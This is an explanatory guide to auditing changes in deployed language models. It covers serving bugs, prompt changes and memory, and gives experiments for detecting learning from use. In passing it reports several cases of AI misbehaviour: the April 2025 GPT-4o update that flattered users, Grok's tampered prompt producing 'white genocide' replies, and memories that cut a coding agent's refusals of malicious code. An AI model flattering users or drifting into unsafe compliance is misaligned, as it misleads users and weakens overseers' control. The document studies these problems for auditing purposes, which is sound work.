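New token-picking code from the same week exposed a compiler bug. The software used a fast approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and the bug sometimes made it lose the most likely one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until engineers removed it. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on factors such as batch size and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4, after about ten days. It did the same for Opus 3 on September 12.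 Its engineers had full access to Sonnet 4 but never managed to reproduce the bug there, so they couldn't say whether it had occurred and reversed the change as a precaution.

Pinning a model ID would not have helped with any of these faults, because they were in the serving system, which also handled requests for pinned models. Using Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI would have helped, because the routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI, and the other two faults didn't affect either platform. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed Opus 3 as affected five days before the postmortem came out, so such logs are worth checking while an investigation is still open.

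### Claude Code in 2026

The three changes behind the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 are easier to trace because they all appeared in the requests that the program sent to the API. A logging proxy would have recorded the effort setting, the instruction to clear old reasoning and the new line in the system prompt ("keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words"). Anthropic restored the higher reasoning setting on April 7, after 34 days. On April 10, after 15 days, it fixed the bug that discarded earlier reasoning. It removed the limit on reply length on April 20, after 4 days.

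The length limit was introduced with a new model, Opus 4.7, on April 16. Anyone who compared Claude Code before and after that date could have been seeing the effects of both new weights and a new prompt. Anthropic separated the two by *ablation*, removing lines from the prompt and rerunning its tests. It found a 3% drop on one evaluation with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the new weights weren't needed to produce the drop.

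Some complaints, though, were about changes in the weights, which removing a line from the prompt wouldn't reverse. A Claude Code user who writes as arknill cites figures from Anthropic's system card, in which the score on a test of finding information in long texts falls from 91.9% for Opus 4.6 to 59.2% for Opus 4.7.

Pinning the model ID would have kept a customer on Opus 4.6, but all three changes affected that model too. Pinning the client program's version would have helped more. arknill stayed on version 2.1.109 and never got the length limit, which came with 2.1.111. But by arknill's dating, someone who had stayed on version 2.1.90 would have had the reasoning bug and missed the fix in 2.1.101. arknill searched the client's changelog and found no entry for either the bug or the length limit.

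### GPT-6's image bug and Grok's prompts

The image bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can't have affected customers for much more than the three days between the models' release and OpenAI's fix. A pinned ID would not have helped, because neither model had an earlier version to go back to.

OpenAI describes a bug in "image encoding" but does not say whether the fix changed the weights. The bug was most likely in the code that prepares images for the model, which belongs to S. But many models use a trained component to turn an image into numbers, and a fault in that component would belong to W. An outside test could show that answers about images had improved while answers to text hadn't, but that result would fit both explanations.

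The 2025 incidents with Grok, xAI's chatbot, came from changes to its prompts. On May 14, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody made an unauthorized change to the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to people on X, according to a company statement reproduced in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). The bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that this stopped after a few hours. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources. Chauvin and colleagues count a third prompt incident that year, which xAI attributed to a bad update.

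A pinned ID fixes only the weights, so it wouldn't have prevented any of this. Customers who called the model directly with their own prompt would presumably have been unaffected, since xAI said the May change was to its bot on X. A monitor could also easily have missed the change. If "a few hours" means five, one test a day at a random time has a 21% chance of falling within that period.

After the May incident, xAI said it would publish its system prompts on GitHub, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. An auditor can send the old and new prompts to the same model and compare the answers, but must trust the company that the bot receives the published prompt. Without a record of the prompts, the auditor may be unable to determine why the bot's behavior changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist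 responses* (2025) describes Grok questioning the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. xAI had not clarified whether the altered prompt was responsible, and nobody outside the company could rule out the model's training as the cause.

### Narrowing down the cause

These steps go roughly from cheap to expensive. They need the saved requests from audit day.

1. Capture a request that the application sends today and send it straight to the model's API. Then send the request saved on audit day. If the old request still gets the old results and the new one doesn't, the application's instructions, settings or memory have changed. If both give new results, the change is behind the API.
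2. Run the client version from audit day next to the current one, with the same model ID in both. If only the current one does worse, look at what it adds to the request.
3. Repeat the saved request at different hours, in different regions and through every company that offers the model, in a new conversation each time.
4. If the weights are public, run a local copy on more than one type of GPU and with several batch sizes to measure harmless numerical variation. Then compare the endpoint with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit copies. If it falls outside that variation and matches the 4-bit copy best, quantization is the leading explanation.
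5. Ask the provider for its deployment log. It should list every change to weights, precision, tokenizer, inference software, hardware, routing, sampling, classifiers and prompts since the audit, with times and the share of traffic affected.

The auditor should ask for the whole log before telling the provider when the outputs changed. Large providers make changes so often that there is often an entry close to any given date. If a provider deploys something every two days on average, at random times, a random two-day window contains at least one deployment 63% of the time. An entry is better evidence if it also matches the affected models and share of traffic, and better still if the outputs return to normal when the provider reverses the change. The right entry can also look harmless. When complaints about Claude rose sharply on August 29, 2025, Anthropic did not immediately connect them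 with that day's load-balancing change.

| What the auditor finds | What it favors | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The saved request works as before, but the application does worse | The application's instructions, settings or memory | The application uses another region or endpoint |
| Good and bad answers alternate on one endpoint | Routing or faulty machines | The provider is trying new weights on part of its traffic |
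| Results follow the time of day | Batch size | A smaller model takes over at busy times |
| Only one provider's endpoint changes | That provider's serving system | That provider installed other weights |
| Independently run endpoints all change on the same day | New weights | A shared component, such as a classifier or prompt template |
| Log probabilities stay the same, but the chosen tokens don't | Sampling | A classifier replaces or blocks some answers |
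| The old behavior returns completely | A reversed change in the serving system | A return to the old weights |

The model's answers alone can't distinguish some weight changes from changes in the serving system. The probability of a token depends on its score z divided by the temperature τ. Halving the temperature doubles z/τ for every token, and so does doubling all the weights in the model's last layer, which produces the scores. Both changes give the same distribution of answers to every prompt, so collecting more answers doesn't help. Log probabilities calculated before the temperature is applied would distinguish them.

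Less exact lookalikes are much more common. Light fine-tuning, 8-bit storage and a new set of kernels can each shift a closed model's log probabilities by a small, lasting amount, and the auditor has no reference copy to show which one caused the shift. Gradual changes are just as ambiguous. If a provider moves its traffic to new chips over several weeks, the average log probabilities drift in one direction, much as they might if it retrained the model nightly on users' conversations.

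## Test whether use of the system changes its weights

To tell nightly retraining on users' conversations from a slow move to new chips, the auditor has to control how the system is used. The auditor teaches the system something it couldn't otherwise know, then checks whether it later gives that information to an unconnected user. The test's design depends on how use could change the weights, because the mechanisms differ in speed and in which users get the changed weights.

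### How use can reach the weights

The best-documented commercial case is Cursor's Tab model, which suggests the next edit while a programmer types and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, showing the suggestion earns on average

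0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with a better than 25% chance. Each training step moves the weights in the direction

E[∇ log π(a | s) · R(s, a)]

where π(a | s) is the probability that the model makes suggestion a in codebase s, and R is the reward. Accepted suggestions become more likely and rejected ones less likely. The formula holds only for suggestions made with the current weights, so after each step Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect fresh data. In September 2025, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, so the whole reduction fell on suggestions they didn't accept.

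Cursor's Composer has a slower update cycle of about five hours. Jackson and colleagues report A/B tests that gave users different versions of Composer 1.5. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor published these figures itself, without error margins. At full pace, a week-long audit of Composer would span more than 30 checkpoints (saved versions of the weights). Neither of Cursor's posts mentions an identifier that customers could use to see which checkpoint answered.

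*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a system that trains a model while serving it to users. The system treats the user's next message as a reaction to the previous answer. A second model scores that answer, a trainer applies gradient updates, and the system loads the new weights into the serving software at defined points.

Sometimes a provider uses live traffic to train a model other than the one that answers. Many servers speed up a large model with a small draft model, which guesses several tokens ahead for the large model to accept or reject. The system in *When RL Meets Adaptive Speculative Training* (2026) trains the draft model on live requests and periodically updates it on the servers. Use therefore changes S, as it does with GPT-5's router. The large model's weights stay the same, and because it checks every guess, the updates should mainly affect speed. If a provider says it trains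 on production traffic, the auditor should ask which model it trains.

A provider can also update a model for only one customer by leaving the shared weights unchanged and loading a LoRA adapter, trained on that customer's data, whenever the customer sends a request. Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to individual organisations, though it hasn't said whether it would use adapters. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, rates memory held inside the model, including adapters and edited weights, as the hardest kind to audit and delete.

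*Test-time training* changes the weights temporarily. The system fine-tunes the model on material in the current request, answers, and discards the update. A later probe from a fresh session would test the original weights.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method that makes such updates last. The model reads a new passage and writes a *self-edit*, which is training material for itself, such as a list of the passage's implications. The system fine-tunes the model on this text, then tests it with questions about the passage without showing the passage again. The system also trains the model on the self-edits that help most, so that it learns to write better ones. Testing each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds.

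A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 32.7% of these questions correctly before any update and 47.0% with SEAL. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that changes the software around the model. But SEAL's self-edits only supply data and settings for a weight update. They are text, so an auditor who obtains them can read what went into the training.

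*ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) transfers an agent's saved experience into its weights. The agent keeps records of past tasks and looks them up when they seem relevant. ENGRAM periodically trains an adapter on selected records. For each skill, it then compares the adapted model without the records to the original model with them. If the adapted model does well enough, ENGRAM removes that skill's records from the searchable store.

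On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, this cut the searchable records from 600 to 269. The answer score was 70.9, compared with 71.1 when the adapted model kept all the records. But 584 of the 600 records came from official training answers, so the result is weak evidence about learning from an agent's own experience. More important for an auditor, clearing the store doesn't remove what the adapter has learned. If an agent behaves the same after someone empties its memory, the weights may be the reason.

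| Mechanism | When the update happens | Who receives it | What record it can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online gradient updates | While the system serves users | Everyone served by that copy | Training steps and the times of weight loads |
| Frequent retraining | Every 1.5 to 5 hours at Cursor | Users of the updated model | One checkpoint per round, with test results |
| Per-customer adapter | Whenever the provider trains it | One customer | An adapter file and its training data |
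| Test-time training | During a request | That request | Possibly none after the answer |
| Self-edits (SEAL) | After new material arrives | Users of the updated copy | The self-edit's text and the new weights |
| Consolidation (ENGRAM) | In periodic rounds | Requests that need an approved skill | Adapter versions and a log of decisions |

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

User feedback can also help train a new snapshot, which the provider then serves under an old name, as with any other moved alias. A clear example is the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

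OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, a ChatGPT user could have talked to the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a corrective prompt, and the old weights again, all under the name GPT-4o.

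The update meets the definition of in-operation parameter change, because different ratings would have produced different weights. It is less certain that the ratings caused the flattery, because the same update included changes related to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. OpenAI could have measured the ratings' contribution by training the same update without them, but it reports no such comparison.

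OpenAI expected the update's effects to be subtle and did not proactively announce it, so an auditor who relied on announcements would have missed it. The company's offline evaluations and A/B tests had looked good, but some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off.

Users' influence can be even less direct. Cognition, the company behind the coding tool Windsurf, writes that production feedback directly drives its training runs. In one case, its developers realised that the agent lacked efficient tools for finding definitions and references in code. They added them to both the product and the training setup, then retrained the model. The new weights therefore depended in part on both the product's performance in use and the developers' response to it.

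### Teach 20 word pairs and withhold 20

If the provider won't say whether it trains on use, the auditor can run a randomised experiment:

1. Use a random generator to make 40 pairs of unrelated words, such as "lantern" and "gravel". The first word is the cue and the second is its partner.
2. Ask the system for the partner of every cue. Replace any pair it gets right.
3. Let the generator choose 20 pairs to teach. Keep the other 20 offline, where no search tool can find them.
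4. Turn memory off and, if there is a setting for it, allow training on the conversations. Use the 20 pairs in ordinary work, for example as code names for projects. State each pair in several different ways, ask for it again later in the conversation, and give correct answers a thumbs-up.
5. Wait until the provider has released at least one update.
6. From a fresh account in a different organisation, with search and memory off, ask for the partners of all 40 cues in random order. Include only the cue in each question, because a question with both words could teach a withheld pair. Have someone who doesn't know which pairs were in which group mark the answers.

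Suppose the system recalls 9 of the 20 taught pairs and none of the withheld ones. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such a split if teaching had no effect. In that case the system would have produced the same nine partners whichever 20 pairs the generator had chosen, and all nine would have landed in the taught group by luck:

p = C(20, 9) / C(40, 9) = 167,960 / 273,438,880 ≈ 0.0006

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The test is one-sided because only extra recalls among the taught pairs would suggest learning. Recalling five taught pairs and no withheld pairs would give p = 0.024, while recalling four and none would give p = 0.053, so the auditor needs at least five taught pairs recalled for significance at the 5% level. If the system recalls any withheld pair, the auditor should look for a leak, since a random pairing is almost impossible to guess.

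The random choice in step 3 makes the comparison valid. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) explains that proving a model trained on some real text requires finding similar texts it didn't train on, and the two groups may differ for other reasons. Drawing the planted text at random from a fixed set of candidates avoids this problem, because every candidate was equally likely to be chosen.

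### Canaries

The experiment adapts a method from *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018). A *canary* is a random phrase that testers add to training data to see whether the model memorises it. In one test, the researchers added "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a model on it. Out of a billion versions of the sentence, each with a different nine-digit number, the model assigned the highest probability to the canary.

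They measure memorisation by *exposure*. If R is the set of candidates and the canary is in place r when the candidates are sorted by probability, then

exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ r

With a billion candidates, the maximum exposure is about 30. A canary in the middle of the list has an exposure of 1, which is about the value to expect when the model has memorised nothing (Jagielski, 2023, *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*).

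Exposure can reveal learning that is too weak to appear in answers. For this reason, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) tests both whether the model produces a planted code and whether it assigns that code a higher probability than alternatives. An auditor could rank each cue's true partner by probability among the 40 partner words, for a maximum exposure of log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3. But an endpoint that returns log probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens will usually leave out an arbitrary word, so this test may need the provider's help.

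With text alone, the auditor can list all 40 partner words in the question and ask the model to choose. A random guess would be right 1 time in 40, and the list doesn't reveal which words belong together.

Carlini and colleagues put their canaries directly into the training data, so they tested only whether a model memorises what it trains on. The word pairs also test whether conversations reach training, so a positive result requires both that the conversations were used in training and that the model memorised the pairs.

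### False positives

Randomisation can show that teaching caused the recall, but the pairs may have reached the fresh account without passing through the weights. Any other route would also carry only the taught pairs, so it could produce the same result of nine against zero.

A search tool may find a document or web page that mentions the pairs, so the auditor should keep them out of shared files and check the responses for tool calls. Turning memory off may disable only an account's own notes, not those it shares with colleagues, which is one reason to use another organisation's account for the probe. If the provider reports input token counts, an unexplained increase may mean that the system is adding saved notes to the question.

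Caches are another possible route, because some systems save complete answers and return them when a later question is similar enough. The auditor can reduce this risk by wording the final questions differently from any asked during teaching.

An older snapshot makes a good control. If the provider still serves one released before the teaching began, the auditor can ask it the same 40 questions. Its weights can't contain the pairs if the pin holds, so if it gives the taught answers, they must be reaching it through its input or from a cache. If only the newer snapshot gives them, with the same tools and memory settings, the weights are the likely route.

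The system may also recall the pairs for other accounts in the customer's organisation but not for accounts outside it. A per-customer adapter or shared memory could cause this. The auditor would need the provider's records to know whether an adapter was loaded.

### Why a null result is weak

A model that recalls nothing may still be learning from use in one of several ways. The simplest explanation is that its weights haven't been updated yet. Composer can get new weights within hours, but Jain notes that most providers release new models only every few months. The auditor should repeat the questions after each release and keep the withheld pairs secret until then. Testing too late can also miss learning. When Zweiger and colleagues updated a model on one passage after another, its performance on the earlier passages gradually declined.

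The provider may also filter its training data. It might exclude business accounts or discard unusual text, such as the auditor's arbitrary word pairs. Cursor, for example, at first discarded every example in which Composer had made an invalid tool call. Some providers also limit what a model can learn from any one person. Differentially private training, which adds noise for this purpose, was the only defense that completely eliminated memorisation in Carlini and colleagues' tests. A model trained this way could learn its users' general habits without memorising any of the auditor's pairs.

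When a model learns from many users, their text dilutes a canary and makes it harder to detect. Carlini and colleagues tested this on Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to complete sentences in emails and was trained on messages from millions of people. They inserted canaries between 1 and 10,000 times and trained the model on about a billion sequences. Canaries inserted once had negligible exposure. Even after 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only 10, meaning the canary was about 1,000 times likelier than a random alternative but still far too unlikely for the model to produce.

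Ten thousand in a billion is 1 in 100,000. Cursor's Tab handles about 33 million requests in two hours, so an auditor would have to repeat each pair about 330 times per round to match that share. Today's models are much larger than Smart Compose and may need fewer repetitions, but a handful of conversations would probably have no detectable effect on a shared model.

An adapter trained on one customer's data is easier to test. Carlini and colleagues also trained a translation model on 100,000 sentence pairs, and it completely memorised a canary they had inserted four times. A null result is therefore stronger evidence that use hasn't changed the weights when the model is small and serves one customer than when millions of people share it.

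Training on a text also doesn't guarantee that the model can answer questions about it. When Zweiger and colleagues fine-tuned their model on the passage alone, its score rose only from 32.7% to 33.5%. When they trained it on 200 passages at once, the score fell to 32.2%. Adding the model's own list of implications to a single passage raised the score to 39.7%, so the auditor should state each pair in several different ways.

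SEAL's best result was a gain of 14.3 percentage points, equal to about a fifth of the questions the model had originally missed. At that rate, the system would recall about 4 of 20 taught pairs, which falls just short of statistical significance. With 100 taught and 100 withheld pairs, recalling five taught pairs and no withheld ones would give p = 0.03. If the true recall rate were 10%, the larger test would have a 98% chance of producing at least five recalls, compared with 4% for the original test of 20 pairs.

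Word pairs are also a poor test for learning from rewards. In the formula for Tab, training adjusts the probability of the model's own action a in situation s. While the auditor is teaching a pair, s includes a conversation containing that pair. A thumbs-up therefore mostly rewards the model for repeating a word from the conversation, which it could already do. The ratings behind the GPT-4o update might have changed the model's manner without teaching it any pairs.

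To test for learning from rewards, the auditor can use 20 questions that each have two equally good answers, such as which of two names to give a temporary file. A coin toss decides which answer gets a thumbs-up and which gets a thumbs-down. Later, a fresh account asks each question many times to see whether the model's preference has moved. If the ratings had no effect, each preference would be equally likely to move toward or away from the rewarded answer, and the probability that at least 16 of the 20 would move toward it is about 0.006. Dilution weakens this test too, since one customer's ratings are a tiny part of the total.

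After a null result, the auditor can report that the system recalled none of the 20 taught pairs by a given date. Even for pairs taught exactly this way, zero out of 20 is compatible with a true recall rate of up to about 14%.

### Gradual and sudden changes

The speed of a change does not reliably distinguish learning from a switch to a new snapshot. Suppose an old snapshot scores 80% on some test, a new one scores 60%, and the provider moves 10% of its traffic to the new one each day. The average score falls by two points a day for ten days, although neither snapshot has learned anything from use. Accumulating memory can also produce a smooth curve with fixed weights.

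Learning from use can look sudden, because providers often collect feedback over a long period and release the result all at once. The GPT-4o update, for example, reached everyone within two days. Even Composer's weights change in steps, and the change looks gradual only if an auditor samples the model less often than Cursor releases checkpoints.

A change that follows a rise in use is also not enough to show that use changes the weights. A busy month may bring more training data, but it also brings larger batches and perhaps new servers. The word-pair experiment avoids this problem because the taught and withheld pairs go through the same releases and busy periods, and differ only in whether the auditor taught them.

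### The logs that would settle the question

The provider can answer the question much more directly than an outside test can. The auditor should ask for:

- the parent of every checkpoint, the date of its training run, and a hash of its weights;
- the sources and dates of its training data, including any conversations, ratings or accepted edits from production;
- the filters and opt-outs that the provider applied to that data;
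- the reward signals and their relative weights;
- the time each checkpoint or adapter entered service, under which name, for which accounts and what share of traffic, with any rollbacks;
- the weight version behind each answer.

Recording which weight version produced each answer is feasible, since some training systems already do it. *Motif 3* (2026) describes training runs that tag every sequence the model generates with the weight version that produced it. Those runs can also load new weights partway through an answer, so the answer can begin with one version and end with the next. If a live service did the same, its log would need to record both versions.

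After the final probe, the auditor can give the provider all 40 pairs and ask it to search its training data. If the search finds the 20 taught pairs and none of the withheld ones, the conversations entered the training data, even if the model reproduced none of the pairs. To learn how the user data affected the model's behavior, the provider would have to repeat the training run without that data.

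A log is only the provider's account of what happened. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that a model's owner can forge a training log that leaves out a chosen data point and still leads plausibly to the same model. A log is therefore much better evidence if the provider committed to it before the dispute, for example by giving the auditor a hash of it at the time of training.

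## Test whether a system with fixed weights still learns

Even if complete provider logs show that nobody has changed the weights since the audit, the system may still have learned from its users through state it retains, such as saved notes. This kind of learning is easier to test than learning in the weights, because an auditor can often copy the notes, remove them or swap them for older ones.

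### How behavior changes while W stays constant

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes such a system with two equations. In the notation used so far, with t as the number of the step, they are roughly

y_t ~ p(y | x_t; W, S, C, M_t)

M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, y_t, f_t)

The first equation is the familiar formula for an answer. In the second, U is the procedure that updates the memory after each step, using the old memory, the input, the output and the feedback f, such as a rating or an error message from a tool. Because this update repeats, M_t depends on everything that has happened since the memory was empty, and the answer to a fixed question can too. W never changes in either equation. Fixed weights therefore guarantee a fixed mapping from input to output only if the memory, S and C are also fixed.

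For example, a company uses an assistant to check expense claims. Its instructions are to approve meals up to €40 and send anything above that to a manager. An employee whose €52 dinner went to the manager replies, "The limit is €60 now," and the assistant saves the note "Meal limit: €60". The next day a colleague submits a €45 lunch. The assistant finds the note and approves the claim. It now approves every meal between €40 and €60 instead of sending it to a manager, including meals that nobody has discussed with it. The €60 limit actually applies only to business trips, so the employee was mistaken and the assistant has learned a false rule.

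The model usually sees only the part of the memory that a search step finds for the current input. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Memento-Skills*, write the behavior of such a system as a weighted average:

π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) p(a | s, c)

Here μ is the probability that the search step picks the stored item c in situation s, and p is the fixed model's probability of taking action a given that item. If the search finds the €60 note for 90% of the relevant claims, and the model approves a claim exactly when it receives the note, the assistant approves 90% of them. A better search step would raise that figure without changing the model or the note.

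### Learning and longer prompts

Adding text to a prompt changes a model's answers, but that alone isn't learning. If a developer pastes the company's travel policy into the instructions, the assistant gives better answers from then on, but the thousandth employee gets the same assistant as the first. Han and colleagues similarly distinguish memory from retrieval, which finds text, and from long context, which fits more of it in. Memory involves deciding what to store and when to update or delete it.

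The test for parameter change during operation also applies to memory. The system learns through M if use affects what M stores and the stored content affects the system's answers to later inputs. The pasted travel policy fails the first condition, and a log of conversations that the model never reads fails the second.

A single conversation is a borderline case of learning. The model takes earlier messages into account, but in an ordinary chat without memory, their effect ends with the conversation. This effect matters to an audit when sessions last for weeks or when the software carries a summary into the next session.

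Length alone can also affect behavior, since models tend to use information less reliably when it is buried in a long input. An auditor can check for this by replacing the system's memory with irrelevant notes of the same length. If the irrelevant notes cause the same change as the real memory, the cause is the input's length, not anything the system learned.

### Forms of retained state

| Form | Who can write it | Who is affected | How to reset it |
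|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation summary | The software that shortens the conversation, usually with the model's help | Whoever continues that session | Start a new session, or reload the full history |
| User profile | The assistant, and often the user in the settings | One user | Delete the entries, or restore a saved copy |
| Retrieved cases | The agent, after a task; in a shared store, every connected agent | Everyone whose agent searches the store | Restore a dated copy of the store |
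| Skill library | The agent, developers, or software that repairs failed skills | Everyone whose task triggers a changed skill | Restore the old skill files and remove new ones |
| Instructions and files | Users, developers, and any agent with permission to edit them | Everyone who works with those files | Restore the old version |
| Session held by the provider | The agent, the customer's program and the provider's software | Whoever continues that session | Open a new session with the old settings and cancel scheduled tasks |

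The auditor should find out how the system chooses what to store. Du distinguishes systems that follow fixed rules, such as summarising every few turns, from those in which the model decides by calling a memory tool and those trained to manage memory. If the model decides, a user may be able to change the memory just by stating something confidently, as the employee did.

A profile can contain generalisations that the user never stated. In one of Du's examples, a user corrects a date format on three separate days, and the system turns these corrections into a lasting preference for writing the day first.

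A change spreads furthest when agents share a memory store. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe Spark, a memory service from their employer, The Memory Company. An entry written by one agent becomes available to every agent connected to the same memory, across users and models. Background software merges and prunes the entries and derives new ones that no agent contributed. An assistant that nobody has used since the audit could therefore behave differently because other assistants' use has changed the shared memory.

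A skill combines instructions with code that the agent can run. When a task fails in Memento-Skills, a system by Zhou and colleagues, the system looks for the skill most responsible and rewrites that skill's files. It can also create new skills. The system checks each rewrite with a generated test and restores the old version if the test fails. That protects against broken skills, but a skill can pass such a test and still make the agent less careful.

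When the provider holds the session, the customer can't see much of the updating. OpenAI launched its Agents API in September 2026 with durable sessions, in which its software manages the conversation and shortens it when necessary. Since October 30, this shortening has run in the background by default, and customers have been able to replace a session's tools partway through. An agent can also schedule its own follow-ups in the same session, so the session's state may change while no user is present. The auditor should save the session's settings and history elsewhere, because providers also close hosted products, as OpenAI did with its older Assistants API on August 26.

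### Learning on the job with frozen weights

Tablan and colleagues tested whether ordinary feedback is enough for a frozen model to improve. They used a benchmark of 97 simulated conversations with bank customers. In each conversation, the agent has to find the bank's rules in about 700 documents and make the right changes to a database. Each agent went through all 97 conversations four times.

The first agent could search the documents but kept no memory between attempts. The second received word after each attempt of whether it had succeeded, and wrote itself a note. The third also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The second and third agents both started with an empty memory. Finally, the researchers made the notes read-only and gave each model the notes the other had built up from corrections.

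| Model | Memory | Success rate over all attempts | Tasks solved at least once, of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Its own, from success or failure alone | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Its own, from corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5's, read-only | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Its own, from corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
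| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large's, read-only | 31.4% | 46 |

In the first round, the three Mistral agents solved 6, 5 and 9 tasks, in the order of the table. By the fourth round, the agent that received corrections solved 23 and the one that learned only from success or failure solved 14, while the agent without memory had not improved. In the table's fourth row, Mistral Large with Sonnet's notes did slightly better than Sonnet without notes, although Mistral Large is by far the weaker model on these tasks. An audit that tested both models without memory would have ranked Sonnet higher.

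The agents may have only stored the answers, because the correction for a failed task is the solution to that task, and the next attempt is at the same task with a newly simulated conversation. Tablan and colleagues counter that the notes are general rules of the form "when this happens, do that", that the simulated customers vary, and that a different model can use the notes. The last point is weak, since a stored answer would also help a different model on the same task.

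Little of the learning appears to have been general. The agent had already written notes about earlier tasks before it attempted most of the first-round tasks, yet its first-round success stayed close to that of the agents without memory. The researchers attribute this to the benchmark, whose tasks each depend on a different rule. The experiment is strong evidence that a frozen system can get better at tasks that recur, but it gives almost no evidence about whether it can get better at new ones. Each condition ran only once, and the feedback was always correct, unlike the employee's remark about the meal limit.

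The order of the attempts matters when an auditor scores such a system, because pooling the attempts can hide learning. A common measure of reliability counts a task only if the agent solves it in all four attempts, so it excludes any task that an agent fails at first and then learns. As a result, all three Mistral agents that started without notes scored 3.1%, even though they had learned some tasks.

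### Separating learning from the test of what was learned

*EvoDisco* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of stored answers by using different tasks for learning and testing. Each agent does a set of training tasks once and may write to its memory after each task. The researchers then freeze the memory, so that the agent can read it but not add to it, and test the agent on new tasks of the same kind. All the agents use the same frozen model, GPT-5-mini.

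The table shows success on the new tasks for three of the seven agents. MemP is an older system that turns successful attempts into step-by-step procedures.

| Benchmark | No memory | MemP | EvoDisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 52.9% | 75.7% | 88.6% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 32.5% | 34.0% | 35.0% |
| Administering a computer | 72.7% | 76.0% | 77.3% |
| Working with a database | 84.9% | 73.4% | 87.1% |

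EvoDisco's memory raised the number of household tasks solved from 74 to 124 of 140. The test tasks were new, so stored answers can't explain the gain. The shopping results differed by 5 tasks in 200, which could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues built the competing systems themselves for this comparison, so EvoDisco's lead over them is less certain than the effect of memory.

The database row shows that experience can make an agent worse. MemP solved about 16 fewer of the 139 tasks than the agent with no memory, and two other systems that retrieve notes did about as badly. The model was already good at these tasks, and the notes seem to have hindered it. An auditor shouldn't assume that a system with more experience is at least as capable as the one in the audit.

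Zhou and colleagues also tested Memento-Skills on new questions, comparing it with a version that could retrieve and use skills but not rewrite them or invent new ones. The full system started with 5 skills and ended with 41 after training on one benchmark, GAIA, and 235 after training on another, Humanity's Last Exam. On 342 new questions from Humanity's Last Exam, its accuracy was 38.7%, against 17.9% for the restricted version. On GAIA it was 66.0% against 52.3%, but with only 65 test questions the gap is about nine questions, or 1.6 standard errors. The GAIA questions have little in common, and the system never used most of its improved skills during the test.

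"Frozen" in these papers refers to the language model. During use, EvoDisco trains a small separate network that decides how to reorganise the memory. Memento-Skills selects skills with a component that was trained beforehand on synthetic requests. A component outside the model can learn while the model's weights stay fixed, as with GPT-5's router, so the auditor should ask about each trained component separately.

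### Experience that makes an agent less safe

The clearest evidence of harm comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They had a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary software repairs, none intended to make it less safe, and summarise the strategies that worked. Then they asked it to write malicious code, with and without those strategies in its input. Adding the strategies lowered the agent's refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of successful attacks from 0.6% to 20.6%. Both tests used the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B.

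Adding a line that told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. That recovered 12.5 of the 45 points lost, or about 28%.

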